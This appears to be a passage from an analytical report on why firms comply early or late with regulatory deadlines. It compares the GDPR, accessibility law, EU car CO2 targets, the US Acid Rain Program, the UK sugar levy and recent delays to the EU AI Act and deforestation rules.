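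Firms began with the duties that were cheap and visible. They rewrote policies and added banners, while 83% of the Ponemon respondents considered preparing to report data breaches the hardest duty. Having a privacy policy was weak evidence that a firm was ready. In January 2018, 94% of the shopping sites that Degeling and colleagues studied had one, slightly more than the finance sites, yet retailers were among the firms that rated themselves least ready.

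Data deletion was an important exception. In the IAPP's 2018 report, 76% of organisations said the GDPR had led them to delete data. Outsiders cannot see these deletions, which remove some of the risk the law was meant to reduce. The figure is self-reported and dates from after the deadline, so it shows that firms did some substantive work but not that they did it early.

### Why so much notice produced so little

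Weak enforcement is the most obvious explanation. The maximum fine under the German accessibility law is €100,000, according to Aktion Barrierefrei's *Präsentation BFSG+BITV*. A shop that saw a 5% chance of the maximum fine would expect to lose €5,000. UDG's audit alone costs more than that, and the shop would still have to pay for repairs. Authorities can also order a shop to stop offering its service, which would cost it far more, but a shop might reasonably expect a warning first. ACM said it would show the worst performers how to improve and take action only if they failed to do so. In Austria, authorities opened fewer than 100 cases in the first year, and the official complaint form was so hard to use that Lebenshilfe's testers could not fill it in on their own.

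Competitors can also put pressure on firms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted in September that some German firms had already received warning letters under competition law, though it was unclear whether the complaints were justified. Letters that arrive after the deadline cannot have caused early compliance, but they may influence firms facing later duties.

The size of the fine cannot be the whole explanation, however. A company with annual sales of €1 billion could face a GDPR fine of up to €40 million, 400 times the German accessibility maximum, yet more than half of the privacy professionals surveyed said their organisations had missed the deadline. Firms' expectations about enforcement probably mattered more. The EU's top court has ruled that pre-ticked consent boxes were already invalid under the law the GDPR replaced. Firms that had ignored that rule for years had little reason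 to expect stricter enforcement of the new one.

Unclear standards gave firms another reason to wait. Degeling and colleagues point out that website owners did not know whether they needed consent just to count their visitors. A companion law on electronic privacy was supposed to settle such questions, but EU legislators were still negotiating it when the GDPR began to apply. A firm that rebuilt its consent system in 2017 risked having to rebuild it again. The technical standard for accessible websites also kept changing. In October 2026, sixteen months after the Accessibility Act began to apply, the German government's accessibility office, the Bundesfachstelle Barrierefreiheit, announced a new version in its *Newsletter 3/2026* (2026).

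Unclear standards explain why firms put off the difficult parts of compliance, but they do less to explain why so many put off the easy parts, where the duties were clear. The GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked consent boxes, and firms didn't need a technical standard to know that customers with disabilities should be able to press the order button. Firms also had little reason to doubt the deadlines, since neither moved, although the deadline for a US web accessibility rule did.

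Customers seem to have put little pressure on firms to comply early, even though inaccessible shops stood to lose many sales. Germany has more than 13 million people with disabilities, and Aktion Mensch says that 61% of them shop online often, compared with 51% of other people. As late as 2026, Halm's *Black Friday* still reported that inaccessible shops were losing sales. But a customer who cannot select a dress size usually goes to another shop, and the first shop may never find out why. Other customers do not notice the problem. Google has said that accessibility alone does not raise a shop's place in its search results, so an accessible shop does not gain visitors that way.

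Privacy policies have the same problem. Research that Degeling and colleagues cite shows that people rarely read them and that many trust a website more simply because it has one. If having a policy is enough to earn that trust, then under the signalling theory a firm has a reason to publish one but no reason to change what it does with the data.

Cost explains much of this record, but it explains the German shops less well. Susanne Baumer of Stiftung Pfennigparade says that accessibility adds little to the cost of a website if the developers plan for it from the start, and much more if they add it later. A shop that rebuilt its website after 2019 could therefore have complied cheaply. Yet the share of accessible shops stayed at just over a fifth between 2023 and 2024. If firms were minimising their costs, it should have risen steadily as shops redesigned their sites. Perhaps few shops rebuilt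 their sites that year, or perhaps their owners did not expect anyone to enforce the law.

Some owners may not have known enough about the duty. All four explanations depend on a firm knowing what the law will require and when, and ACM's study found that knowledge varied widely even after the duty applied. Long notice does not help a firm that learns of the duty in the last few months. Neither law set an interim target, so an owner could remain unaware of the rule until the deadline.

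## How timetables shaped compliance with car emissions standards and the UK sugar levy

The GDPR and the European Accessibility Act each gave firms a single distant deadline, and few firms complied early. The EU instead tightened its emissions limits for cars in steps, while American power plants could save credits for cutting pollution early, and British drinks companies could avoid a tax by changing their recipes before it began. Compliance with these laws is also easier to study, because emissions and sugar content are measured against set numbers.

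### Car emissions targets five years apart

In 2009 the EU adopted limits on the carbon dioxide (CO2) that new cars emit. The limits apply to averages, so a manufacturer can sell a car with high emissions if it also sells enough cars with low ones. The average for all new cars had to reach 130 grams per kilometre (g/km) by 2015 and 95 g/km by 2020. Each manufacturer had its own target, which was looser for makers of heavier cars, and had to pay a fine if it missed that target.

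New cars reached the 2015 limit in 2013, without much effort by manufacturers, according to *Analysis of emissions from new cars in 2020* (2021) by Transport & Environment (T&E), a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. Average emissions fell by about 1.2% a year before the law and about 3.5% a year under the first target, according to *Regulatory design elements* (2021), a fact sheet by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Reaching the limit in 2013 was only partly early compliance, because manufacturers' individual targets had applied since 2012 and two companies missed theirs in 2013.

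Emissions then rose from a low of 118 g/km in 2016 to 122 g/km in 2019. The ICCT puts the increase at about 0.5% a year from 2016 to 2019, while T&E, which measures from the low point, puts it at 1.2%. The share of new cars that emitted less than 95 g/km fell from 14% in 2016 to 10% in 2019, then jumped to 26% in 2020, when 95 g/km became the limit.

The ICCT blames the five-year gap between targets, which let manufacturers concentrate on emissions in the target year and, in the years between, use better engine technology to offer more power or earn more profit. It recommended annual targets, which the United States and China already had.

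Annual targets reduce total pollution even if the final limit stays the same. Suppose manufacturers sell a million cars a year, and each car covers 150,000 km in its lifetime. One timetable keeps the CO2 limit at 130 g/km for four years and cuts it to 95 in the fifth. Another lowers it by 7 g/km every year, so it also reaches 95 in the fifth. If manufacturers do only what the limit requires, cars sold under the second timetable will emit 10.5 million tonnes less CO2 over their lifetimes. But manufacturers redesign a model only every few years, so they may struggle to improve by the same amount each year. The ICCT therefore suggested letting them bank credit for beating a target and use it later.

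Emissions after 2020 fit this explanation less well. In June 2021 the ICCT warned that progress had stalled again, and that manufacturers could comply until 2029 without selling a larger share of electric cars. Emissions nevertheless kept falling, and by 2023 they were 28% below their 2019 level, according to the European Environment Agency. The target had not become stricter in the meantime, but buyers had subsidies and tax breaks for electric cars, and manufacturers may also have been preparing for later targets.

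Emissions were flat in 2024, the year before a stricter target was due. The EU later relaxed that target. Manufacturers may have been waiting for the deadline again. But the agency attributes the lack of progress to a fall in battery-electric cars' share of sales, from 15.5% to 14.5%, and weaker demand could also explain that fall.

### How much emissions fell in 2020

The ICCT reported that average CO2 emissions from new cars fell by about 20% in 2020, to about 97 g/km. The final figures in the European Commission's *CO2 emissions from new cars in Europe plummeted in 2020* (2022) show a fall of 12%, to 107.5 g/km. The figures probably differ because the Commission averaged emissions across all new cars sold, while the ICCT used the lower average that counted towards the targets.

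Several concessions lowered the official average. In 2020 each manufacturer could leave out its highest-emitting 5% of cars. It could also claim "super-credits", which counted a car emitting less than 50 g/km as more than one car. Suppose a company sells 95 petrol cars that emit 115 g/km and five electric cars that emit nothing. Its true average is 109 g/km, but if each electric car counts twice, the average falls to 104 g/km. Manufacturers could also earn credits for approved technologies whose benefits the standard test did not measure.

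These concessions can roughly explain the 10.5 g/km gap between the two figures. Super-credits could lower a manufacturer's average by up to 7.5 g/km, and the technology credits lowered it by about 1 g/km. The excluded cars would then have to explain the remaining 2 g/km or so. If those cars averaged 155 g/km, excluding them would lower the average by 2.5 g/km.

The Commission's final data showed that six car manufacturers and two groups of manufacturers had missed their 2020 targets. Together with one van maker, they owed nearly €510 million in fines. Fifteen months before the Commission released the data, the ICCT had also written that every manufacturer had met its target "without any substantial fines".

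The fines, about €44 for each new car registered that year, show that the ICCT was wrong that every manufacturer complied. They were much larger than the fines for the whole period from 2013 to 2019, which totalled about €20 million, but small compared with what the industry might have paid. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, calculated that manufacturers would have owed €12.7 billion without the concessions.

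### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The EU measures a car's emissions in a laboratory, but cars usually emit more on the road. Between 2009 and 2019, new cars' laboratory emissions fell by 16%, from 145.7 to 122.3 g/km, while their road emissions fell by less than 7%. The European Court of Auditors cites ICCT estimates that road emissions were 17% above laboratory emissions in 2009 and about 38% above them in 2018.

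The auditors found that the gap grew mainly because manufacturers exploited loopholes in the test, which dated from the 1970s. Cars also became heavier and more powerful, which cancelled out improvements in engine technology. Manufacturers met the 2015 target early on the legal measure but delivered little of the intended reduction on the road, which is close to symbolic compliance.

A stricter test became compulsory for new models in 2017 and closed about half of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Road emissions began to fall steadily only in 2020, mainly because manufacturers sold more electric cars. But plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine, made up almost half of the electric cars sold that year. Early data for 2021 put their average emissions at 39.6 g/km in the laboratory and 139.4 g/km on the road. Many were company cars whose drivers had little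 reason to charge them, because their employers paid for the petrol.

### The rush to buy old trucks

A deadline for new products can also encourage customers to buy more of the old ones before it takes effect. Suppose a truck costs $100,000 before a new emissions standard applies and $108,000 afterwards. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, buying the truck a year sooner costs a haulage firm about $8,000, so the firm saves money by bringing forward any purchase planned for the first year after the deadline.

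*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) models what limits such a pre-buy. When new trucks become more expensive, firms buy fewer of them and freight prices rise, so trucks bought before the deadline earn more. But the extra trucks compete for the same freight and push its price down in the meantime. Firms stop buying early when the income lost to lower freight prices before the deadline cancels out the expected gain after it.

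The researchers tested the model on a US standard that the EPA completed in 2001 for trucks from the 2007 model year. The standard cut the limit on soot and other particles by 90% and tightened limits on other pollutants. The EPA expected it to add about $3,200 to the price of a truck. Industry analysts predicted $7,000 to $10,000, and some advised customers to buy early.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted monthly truck sales from economic growth, oil prices, the year and the season, then compared actual sales with those predictions around July 2007, which they treat as the date the standard took effect. Firms bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted in the seven months before, and about 5,200 fewer in the seven months after. Average sales were about 14,400 a month. The two changes were similar in size, so firms may simply have bought trucks earlier than they otherwise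 would have. In the published version (2018), they estimate that firms bought 31,164 extra trucks before the standard, causing up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes.

The total is uncertain because the monthly estimate ranged from about 2,200 to 7,400 when the researchers changed the window from seven months to five or six. Their method may also miss purchases made earlier in the rush. The seven-month window begins in December 2006, so if the surge lasted all year, the model would count the earlier purchases as part of a good year for sales. Transport Topics' *Truck Sales Plunge 58.8% in September* (2007) reported record sales of 284,008 heavy trucks in 2006 and projected about 155,800 for 2007.

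Others doubt that the pre-buy was large. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared trucks with cars and lighter vehicles, and found no sign that purchases before several deadlines affected employment in truck manufacturing. Citing this work, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* accepts that sales rose strongly before 2007 but finds no statistical evidence of a drop afterwards. It suggests that the rise came from purchases firms had put off since the recession of the early 2000s.

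Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected cars as a comparison because the economy and oil prices affect car and truck sales differently. Employment could also have stayed steady during a pre-buy, since a manufacturer might use overtime instead of hiring. Their account seems more likely, especially given the collapse in raw sales, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

An earlier pre-buy hurt firms that complied early. After several engine manufacturers broke US emissions rules, the EPA reached agreements with them that brought forward the deadline for their next generation of engines. Haulage firms initially bought more trucks with old engines. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the makers of the new engines lost customers to competitors that had a later deadline or paid penalties instead of complying.

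Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest phasing in a standard so that prices do not jump. If the $8,000 increase came in four annual steps of $2,000, avoiding one step would justify buying a truck only about three months early. A truck bought just before a step would also miss only part of the improvement in emissions. But the first steps would have to come before the original deadline, or the phase-in would delay cleaner trucks.

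They also suggest giving manufacturers credits for complying early. A manufacturer that sold clean trucks early might use its credits to sell some of the older type after the deadline, so customers would have less reason to buy before then.

### Saving credit for early pollution cuts

The US Acid Rain Program tested this kind of reward on a large scale. It limited power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Each year the government gave plants a fixed number of permits, called allowances, each covering one ton of emissions. Plants could use them, sell them or bank them for later years.

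The programme began in 1995 with 263 of the most polluting generating units, and 182 others soon joined them. A second phase in 2000 tightened the limits on these units and extended the programme to more than 2,000 units, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program*.

Banking gave plants a reason to prepare for the second phase during the first. Suppose cutting an extra ton costs $100 in 1995 and will cost $200 in 2000, after plants have used up the cheapest methods. At a discount rate of 8%, spending $200 in 2000 is equivalent to spending $136 in 1995. A plant that cuts the ton in 1995 and banks the allowance saves $36. Each additional early cut costs more, so plants stop banking when the saving disappears.

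SO2 emissions in 1995 were almost 40% below the required level. Ellerman and Montero report in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading* that plants received 38.1 million allowances over the five years of the first phase and used only 26.4 million. They estimate that plants would have emitted about 48 million tons without the programme. The law therefore required plants to cut about 10 million tons, and they cut about 21 million. By cutting more than the first phase required, plants prepared early for the second.

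Banking affected the timing of plants' pollution more than the total amount, because each saved allowance permitted a ton of emissions later. In 2000 and 2001, plants used 2.8 million banked allowances to emit more than the new limit alone would have let them. The early cuts still mattered because people breathed cleaner air sooner. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute more than 95% of the programme's benefits to better human health.

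Ellerman and Montero compared the number of allowances plants saved with the number that firms minimising their costs over time would have saved, and found the plants' saving reasonably efficient. This supports the idea that plants were responding to the reward for early cuts, rather than saving so many allowances by mistake. Many observers thought that plants had saved too many, and forecasts made before the programme began had ranged from 2 million to 10 million tons in total.

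Railway deregulation also helped by greatly reducing the cost of bringing low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern power plants. Switching to this coal was already becoming more attractive before the programme began, so some plants might have cut their emissions anyway. The cheaper coal also made early cuts unusually affordable, and the same reward might produce less in an industry without a cheap alternative.

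The rules were also hard to evade. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously, and a plant without enough allowances had to pay $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and make up the shortfall. Compliance was nearly 100%. But the value of banked allowances depended on the government keeping the system in place. Schmalensee and Stavins describe how later court decisions and new regulations caused the allowance market to collapse.

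### How drinks companies prepared for the UK sugar levy

The UK government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy on 16 March 2016 and began charging it on 6 April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay according to how much sugar a drink contains.

| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 g | None |
| 5 g to less than 8 g | 18p |
| 8 g or more | 24p |

Pure fruit juice, drinks made mostly of milk and the products of very small companies were exempt.

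The sugar levy is a tax, so a company that leaves the sugar in its drinks and pays has complied fully, whereas a website that ignores the GDPR breaks the law. Companies that reduced sugar before April 2018 were therefore acting early to avoid a cost. The levy is still useful evidence on timing because companies knew the start date, the sugar threshold and the tax rate.

That price gave companies a strong reason to get below 5 g. Suppose a company sells 10 million litres a year of a drink with 9 g of sugar per 100 ml. It would owe £2.4 million a year if it kept the recipe and £1.8 million if it cut the sugar to 6 g. It would owe nothing at 4.9 g, so the final cut of 1.1 g would save three times as much as the first cut of 3 g.

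In *Impact of the announcement and implementation*, Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) used supermarket websites to track the sugar content of drinks from September 2015 to February 2019. They projected the pre-announcement trend forward and compared it with what companies sold. They did the same for exempt drinks, whose sugar content the levy should not have affected. The table shows the difference from the projected trend, in percentage points, in the share of drinks with more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml.

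| Date | Drinks the levy could cover | Branded | Supermarkets' own brands | Exempt drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016, 50 days after the announcement | −0.1 | −1.1 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| February 2018, 50 days before the levy | −19.5 | −23.8 | −11.5 | −5.8 |
| May 2018, 50 days after the levy began | −30.7 | −38.3 | −12.2 | −6.9 |
| February 2019 | −33.8 | −43.5 | −9.4 | −7.9 |

Companies had made more than half of the eventual change 50 days before the UK sugar levy began, and another third by 50 days after. Progress was slow at first and sped up just before the levy began, so many companies acted early, but not by much. By February 2019, about 15% of the drinks that the levy could cover had more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, compared with an expected 49% without the levy.

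The true effect may be somewhat smaller. The researchers projected a three-year trend from only about six months of data from before the announcement. The share of exempt drinks above 5 g also fell, and subtracting that change would reduce the final effect from 34 points to about 26. Supermarkets had already been cutting sugar in their own brands. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* found that Tesco and Asda, but no other companies, had announced plans to do so before the levy.

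Companies kept changing their products after the levy began. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* followed one major supermarket until March 2020 and found that the share of drinks below the threshold continued to rise gradually.

### How the levy affected what people drank

Counting products gives a rarely bought drink as much weight as a popular one. *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?* (Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp, 2023) addressed this by combining the recipes of the 100 leading brands with sales records from about 45,000 shops. Companies changed their recipes at different times, so the researchers could compare brands that had already cut their sugar with brands that had not yet.

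After a brand cut its sugar, the calories people bought from it fell by about half, while its sales barely changed. By January 2020, new recipes among these brands had cut the calories people bought by 5.1 billion a week. Higher prices for the brands that paid the levy cut another 1.2 billion, though customers replaced 0.2 billion of those with other drinks. New recipes therefore accounted for about 84% of the reduction, and companies introduced most of them before the levy took effect. For all soft drinks, the estimated total reduction was 6,600 calories per UK resident per year.

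The drinks company AG Barr supplied the data and employed one of the three authors. The data were unusually detailed, but the company had an interest in how people judged the industry's response.

Pell, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory changes in British household purchases of soft drinks*, used records from about 30,000 people. However, they found no detectable change in the total sugar that households bought in drinks two years after the levy was announced, just before it began. Each household bought 6.4 g less sugar a week in drinks with 5 to 8 g per 100 ml, but 6.1 g more in drinks below the 5 g threshold. Companies may have moved some drinks from the first group to the second by removing only a little sugar.

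The two studies disagree partly because they cover different purchases and periods. The shop records include drinks that people consumed away from home, which the household records leave out. Pell and colleagues measured purchases in early 2018, when many new recipes had only just reached the shops, whereas Dickson and colleagues continued until 2020. Recipes clearly changed before the levy began, but it is less certain how much this had reduced people's sugar intake by then.

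The timing of the new recipes fits the cost explanation. Fanta and Dr Pepper had already replaced some of their sugar with sweetener in 2013 and 2014, and they were among the first brands to get below the sugar threshold after the levy was announced. Companies that had to start from scratch needed longer. Changing a recipe early also seems to have carried little commercial risk, since customers kept buying the drinks.

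Coordination may have helped too. A company that removes sugar risks losing customers to competitors that do not. If the levy had risen with each gram of sugar, companies would have struggled to guess how much competitors would cut. The 5 g threshold made this easier to predict, and Dickson and colleagues suggest that it served as a focal point. All the major brands that changed their recipes settled just below it. The main brands that kept their recipes and paid the levy were full-sugar Coca-Cola and Pepsi, Monster and Red Bull.

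A threshold gives companies no reason to cut sugar further once a drink is below it. In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would lower the threshold from 5 g to 4.5 g of sugar per 100 ml and give companies until 1 January 2028 to adapt. A company that cut a drink to 4.9 g, and so avoided the original levy, will therefore have to change the recipe again or pay. Under the government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, milky drinks with added sugar will also lose their exemption.

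### Which features of a timetable encourage early action

Any two of these laws differ in more than one way, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much each feature contributes to compliance. A measurable threshold seems to help. A drinks company could test its own product and know whether it would owe the levy, while a website owner in 2017 could not be sure what the GDPR required. But firms aim for whatever the authority measures. The power plants' monitors recorded actual chimney emissions, which left less room for manipulation than the laboratory test for cars.

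Rewards for early action probably explain much of the difference in how power plants and car manufacturers responded to phased limits. Both industries had a first limit and then a stricter one five years later. Power plants could save credit for doing more than the first limit required, and they cut emissions by twice as much as they had to. A car manufacturer that did better than its target in 2017 gained no credit towards the 2020 target, and car manufacturers' emissions rose. Cheap low-sulphur coal may also account for some of the difference.

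Known penalties appear to be more effective at making firms comply on time than at making them comply early. Drinks companies could calculate what they would owe from April 2018, and many changed their recipes shortly before then. Most car manufacturers likewise met their 2020 targets after years of rising emissions. A known penalty can still lead firms to start early when the necessary changes take a long time.

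Intermediate steps give firms a nearer deadline. Car emissions fell quickly while manufacturers were working towards the 2015 limit and again when the 2020 limit applied, but not in between. Progress can also continue without a new step. Emissions kept falling between 2020 and 2023 without a stricter target, while governments were paying people to buy electric cars.

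## What postponed deadlines do to early preparation

Drinks companies had little reason to doubt that the sugar levy would start in April 2018. Firms have more reason to doubt the deadlines in newer laws, because US and EU authorities have recently postponed duties on web accessibility, AI, deforestation and sustainability reporting. Two of these delays took effect less than a week before the deadline. The delays bear on the disputed question of whether firms prepare early only if they believe the deadline will hold.

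### Why firms may not believe a deadline

If few firms are ready when a deadline arrives, legislators can either penalise much of an industry or postpone the duty. Postponing is usually easier. Firms that expect a delay have less reason to prepare, which makes the delay more likely.

The firm in the timing model can comply now for $10 million or rush the work in two years for $13 million. Suppose the rule is certain to survive, but legislators may postpone the deadline by two years just before it arrives. If they do, a firm that waited could do the work at normal speed for $10 million, or $8.6 million in present value.

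| Choice | Cost if the date holds ($ million, present value) | Cost if the date moves ($ million, present value) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply now | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Wait | 11.1 | 8.6 |

Complying now saves $1.1 million if the date holds and wastes $1.4 million if it is postponed. On cost alone, the firm should comply now only if it thinks the date has at least a 56% chance of holding. In the earlier model, where the rule might disappear altogether, the threshold was 90%. Doubt about the date weakens the case for complying early less than doubt about the rule does, because a firm still has to meet a postponed rule eventually.

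If legislators will keep the date only when at least half of all firms are ready, a firm will prepare if it expects most others to, because it can then rely on the date, and wait if it expects most others to wait, because it can then rely on a delay. Either expectation comes true if enough firms share it. Each postponement also makes another easier to imagine, including for other laws by the same legislature.

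### A US deadline that moved with four days left

In April 2024 the US Department of Justice required state and local governments to make their websites and apps accessible to people with disabilities. Governments with populations of 50,000 or more had until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones had until 26 April 2027. On 20 April 2026, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved these dates to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. The department invited comments only afterwards.

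University associations had asked for a delay or more guidance. The Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small organisations, wanted more time or an exemption for small governments. School associations said their members lacked money and staff. The National Federation of the Blind argued against a delay, saying officials had already spent 14 years considering the rule. A group of accessibility organisations said a delay would penalise universities and colleges that had worked to comply.

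The department concluded that it had overestimated how much governments could do in the time allowed. It had expected technology to help more, but judged that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible pages on a large scale. It also worried about lawsuits. People with disabilities can sue a government directly, so declining to enforce the rule would not have protected unprepared governments.

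The department denied that the delay penalised anyone who had already complied. Its own savings estimate makes this hard to accept. It expected governments to save $2.8 billion over ten years, about $1 billion of it from doing $16.9 billion of initial work a year later and the rest from avoiding a year of upkeep. The estimate assumes that nobody had yet spent money on the initial work, even though the deadline was four days away. A county that finished the work in 2025 saves nothing from postponing it, so it is worse off than if it had waited. The department could not estimate how much people with disabilities would lose.

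The new dates could change too. The department plans to reconsider the substance of the rule, and says it expects to keep the new deadline if it proposes no changes and finds no grounds for further delay. A county that had not yet started preparing could reasonably see this as a reason to wait.

The regulated bodies here are public, so they have no investors to impress and few competitors. The case is therefore better evidence of how authorities respond when regulated bodies aren't ready than of how firms respond to delay. Some firms are still affected, because the rule also covers websites and apps that governments get from contractors.

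### The EU's delay for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, by a year to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose AI models did not change. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2026 deadline.

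The AI Act relies on technical standards that spell out how to meet its duties, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The preamble to the regulation that postponed the deadline, on EUR-Lex, says that these standards, the alternative guidance and the national authorities were all behind schedule, and that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the aim was to prevent legal uncertainty. Members approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

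The negotiations also created uncertainty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties should apply six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and by a fixed date at the latest. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, writes that everyone had been working towards August 2026 until this proposal made the date unclear. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, and had broadly agreed on them when talks collapsed on 28 April 2026 over a different question, whether AI in regulated products should fall under the AI Act at all. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reminded companies at the time that August was still the legal deadline. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

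If the deadline had been tied to the standards, firms could not have won a delay just by being unprepared. But industry experts help write the standards, so their employers might have gained by letting that work drag on. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they can arrive before the standards are ready. Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* notes that it is unclear what happens in that case, although the Commission can issue its own specifications as a fallback.

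Critics opposed the wider package for opposite reasons. Casovan reports that more than 40 civil society organisations warned that moving AI in regulated products out of the AI Act could weaken the rules instead of simplifying them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", which would mean that the EU delayed the law's requirements without fixing them.

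The delay also widened an exemption. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the duties take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and a company that has sold one unit can keep selling identical ones. Companies therefore have sixteen more months to launch stand-alone systems under the old rules, much as haulage firms bought trucks built to the old emissions standard before a new one took effect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

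### Whether companies stopped preparing for the AI Act

Many companies had done little before anyone proposed a delay. Silicon.eu's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act* describes a survey of 602 German companies for the industry association Bitkom, conducted soon after the law entered into force. Only 24% had begun to engage with it, including 3% that had studied it in depth, and another 24% had never heard of it. In Deloitte's *Umfrage AI Act* (2024), 48.6% of companies had not yet prepared intensively. The deadline was about two years away and seemed firm, so doubt about the date cannot explain these figures.

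The proposal seems to have slowed some of the companies that had started. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, reported in January that companies were cutting back compliance investments and reordering priorities. Experts told them they might do better to prepare anyway, because early movers gain an advantage.

Customers gave some suppliers a reason to keep preparing. Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, notes that a company buying AI software still has to decide whether it can safely use the product for several years, so it may ask for evidence of compliance when renewing a contract, whatever the legal date. Sharma also warns that some suppliers will treat the extra time as a reason to delay this work. Roccia says many organisations kept paying for staff training in AI even though the EU was considering weakening the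 duty to provide it, because they needed the training for their own management.

This evidence comes from journalists and compliance specialists, and the specialists have an interest in telling companies to keep preparing. None of it measures how many companies slowed down or by how much. Dorsey's study of power plants awaiting a court ruling remains better evidence that uncertainty delays investment. The AI reports suggest the same pattern, except that customer demand can partly replace a legal deadline.

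### Companies that fought to keep a deadline

Firms that prepared for the EU's deforestation regulation are among those with the most to lose from a delay. To sell products made from coffee, cocoa, palm oil and other commodities, a company must show that the commodities did not come from recently deforested land. It may have to trace its supplies back to individual farms, which is slow and expensive.

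The regulation was first due to apply to larger companies on 30 December 2024, but the EU has postponed it twice, by a year each time. The current dates are 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most smaller ones (Mercer, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*, 2026). According to Packaging Europe, the Commission blamed the second delay on computer systems that were not ready. The law also faced strong opposition from industry and from trading partners such as the United States and Brazil (The Dairy Site, *Food giants urge EU to stick to deforestation law timeline*, 2025).

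In November 2024, Nestlé, Mars, Ferrero and Unilever opposed the first delay to the EU deforestation law, saying it put investment at risk (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 2024). In October 2025, 26 companies and other organisations signed a letter against the second delay. A follow-up letter, quoted in ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars Warn that Delaying EU Deforestation Law Would Create Uncertainty, Disengagement*, said that suspending the law would impose substantial sunk costs on companies that had invested and "reward the laggards". The companies also objected to a clause that would reopen the rules for simplification, because the requirements they had paid to meet might then change.

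The companies' motives were probably mixed. A chocolate maker that has traced its cocoa has higher costs than a competitor that has not, and the law would remove that disadvantage. Opposing a delay is also good publicity for a company that buys large amounts of cocoa or palm oil. The letters do not show how much each company had spent, or whether it slowed its preparations once the first delay passed.

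Other companies still doubted the date in 2026. In September, *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reported that a webinar for Australian exporters seemed to have removed any doubt that the law would go ahead. The deadline was then three months away, and the law had been enacted more than three years earlier. In October, *Who's implementing EUDR?* (Mongabay, 2026) introduced a series on how soy, cocoa and palm oil businesses were adapting and where they were falling short. Some small producers outside Europe have to be ready before their own deadline because larger European buyers need their records.

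### When a delay becomes a repeal

The EU's sustainability reporting law was worse for some of the firms that prepared early. It requires companies to publish detailed information on matters such as their emissions and working conditions. The largest listed companies had to start with reports on 2024, and other large companies with reports on 2025. In April 2025 the EU gave the second group two more years. By then, a company in that group that meant to report on time should have been collecting 2025 data since January.

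In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Most of the second group fell below at least one of these thresholds. A company with 600 employees that had built a reporting system in 2024 had therefore prepared for a requirement that would never apply to it.

Germany had not written the law into its national rules by the end of 2024, so its largest listed companies could have kept to older, looser requirements. Many still used the new EU standards, at least in part, in their reports on 2024. They had already done much of the work, and publishing the results cost little more. This is consistent with the cost explanation, but it is a poor guide to the second group, because those companies were smaller and had more work left to do.

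Firms may learn from this to treat a delay as evidence about whether the rule will survive. In the model above, a firm that expects only a postponement needs to be 56% sure of the date before it prepares early. If it sees the postponement as a first step towards repeal, the confidence it needs rises towards 90%. The US accessibility rule now has this problem too, because the department may change what the rule requires before the new deadline.

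### Averaging the 2025 car target

In 2025 the EU softened a car emissions target without formally changing it. From 2025, manufacturers had to cut the average emissions of their new cars to 15% below 2021 levels or pay fines. As sales of electric cars fell short of expectations, the industry warned that fines could run to billions of euros. Legislators let each manufacturer meet the target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in each year.

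Suppose a manufacturer with a target of 94 g/km sells the same number of cars each year. Its cars can now emit 100 g/km in 2025 and 94 in 2026, as long as they emit no more than 88 in 2027. Unlike a plain delay, averaging requires a manufacturer that starts late to make up the excess later. It also rewards a manufacturer for beating the target in 2025 by letting it use the surplus in the next two years. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could have sold that surplus by pooling its cars with those of a company that was over its target. Averaging makes such deals less valuable because the other company needs them less urgently.

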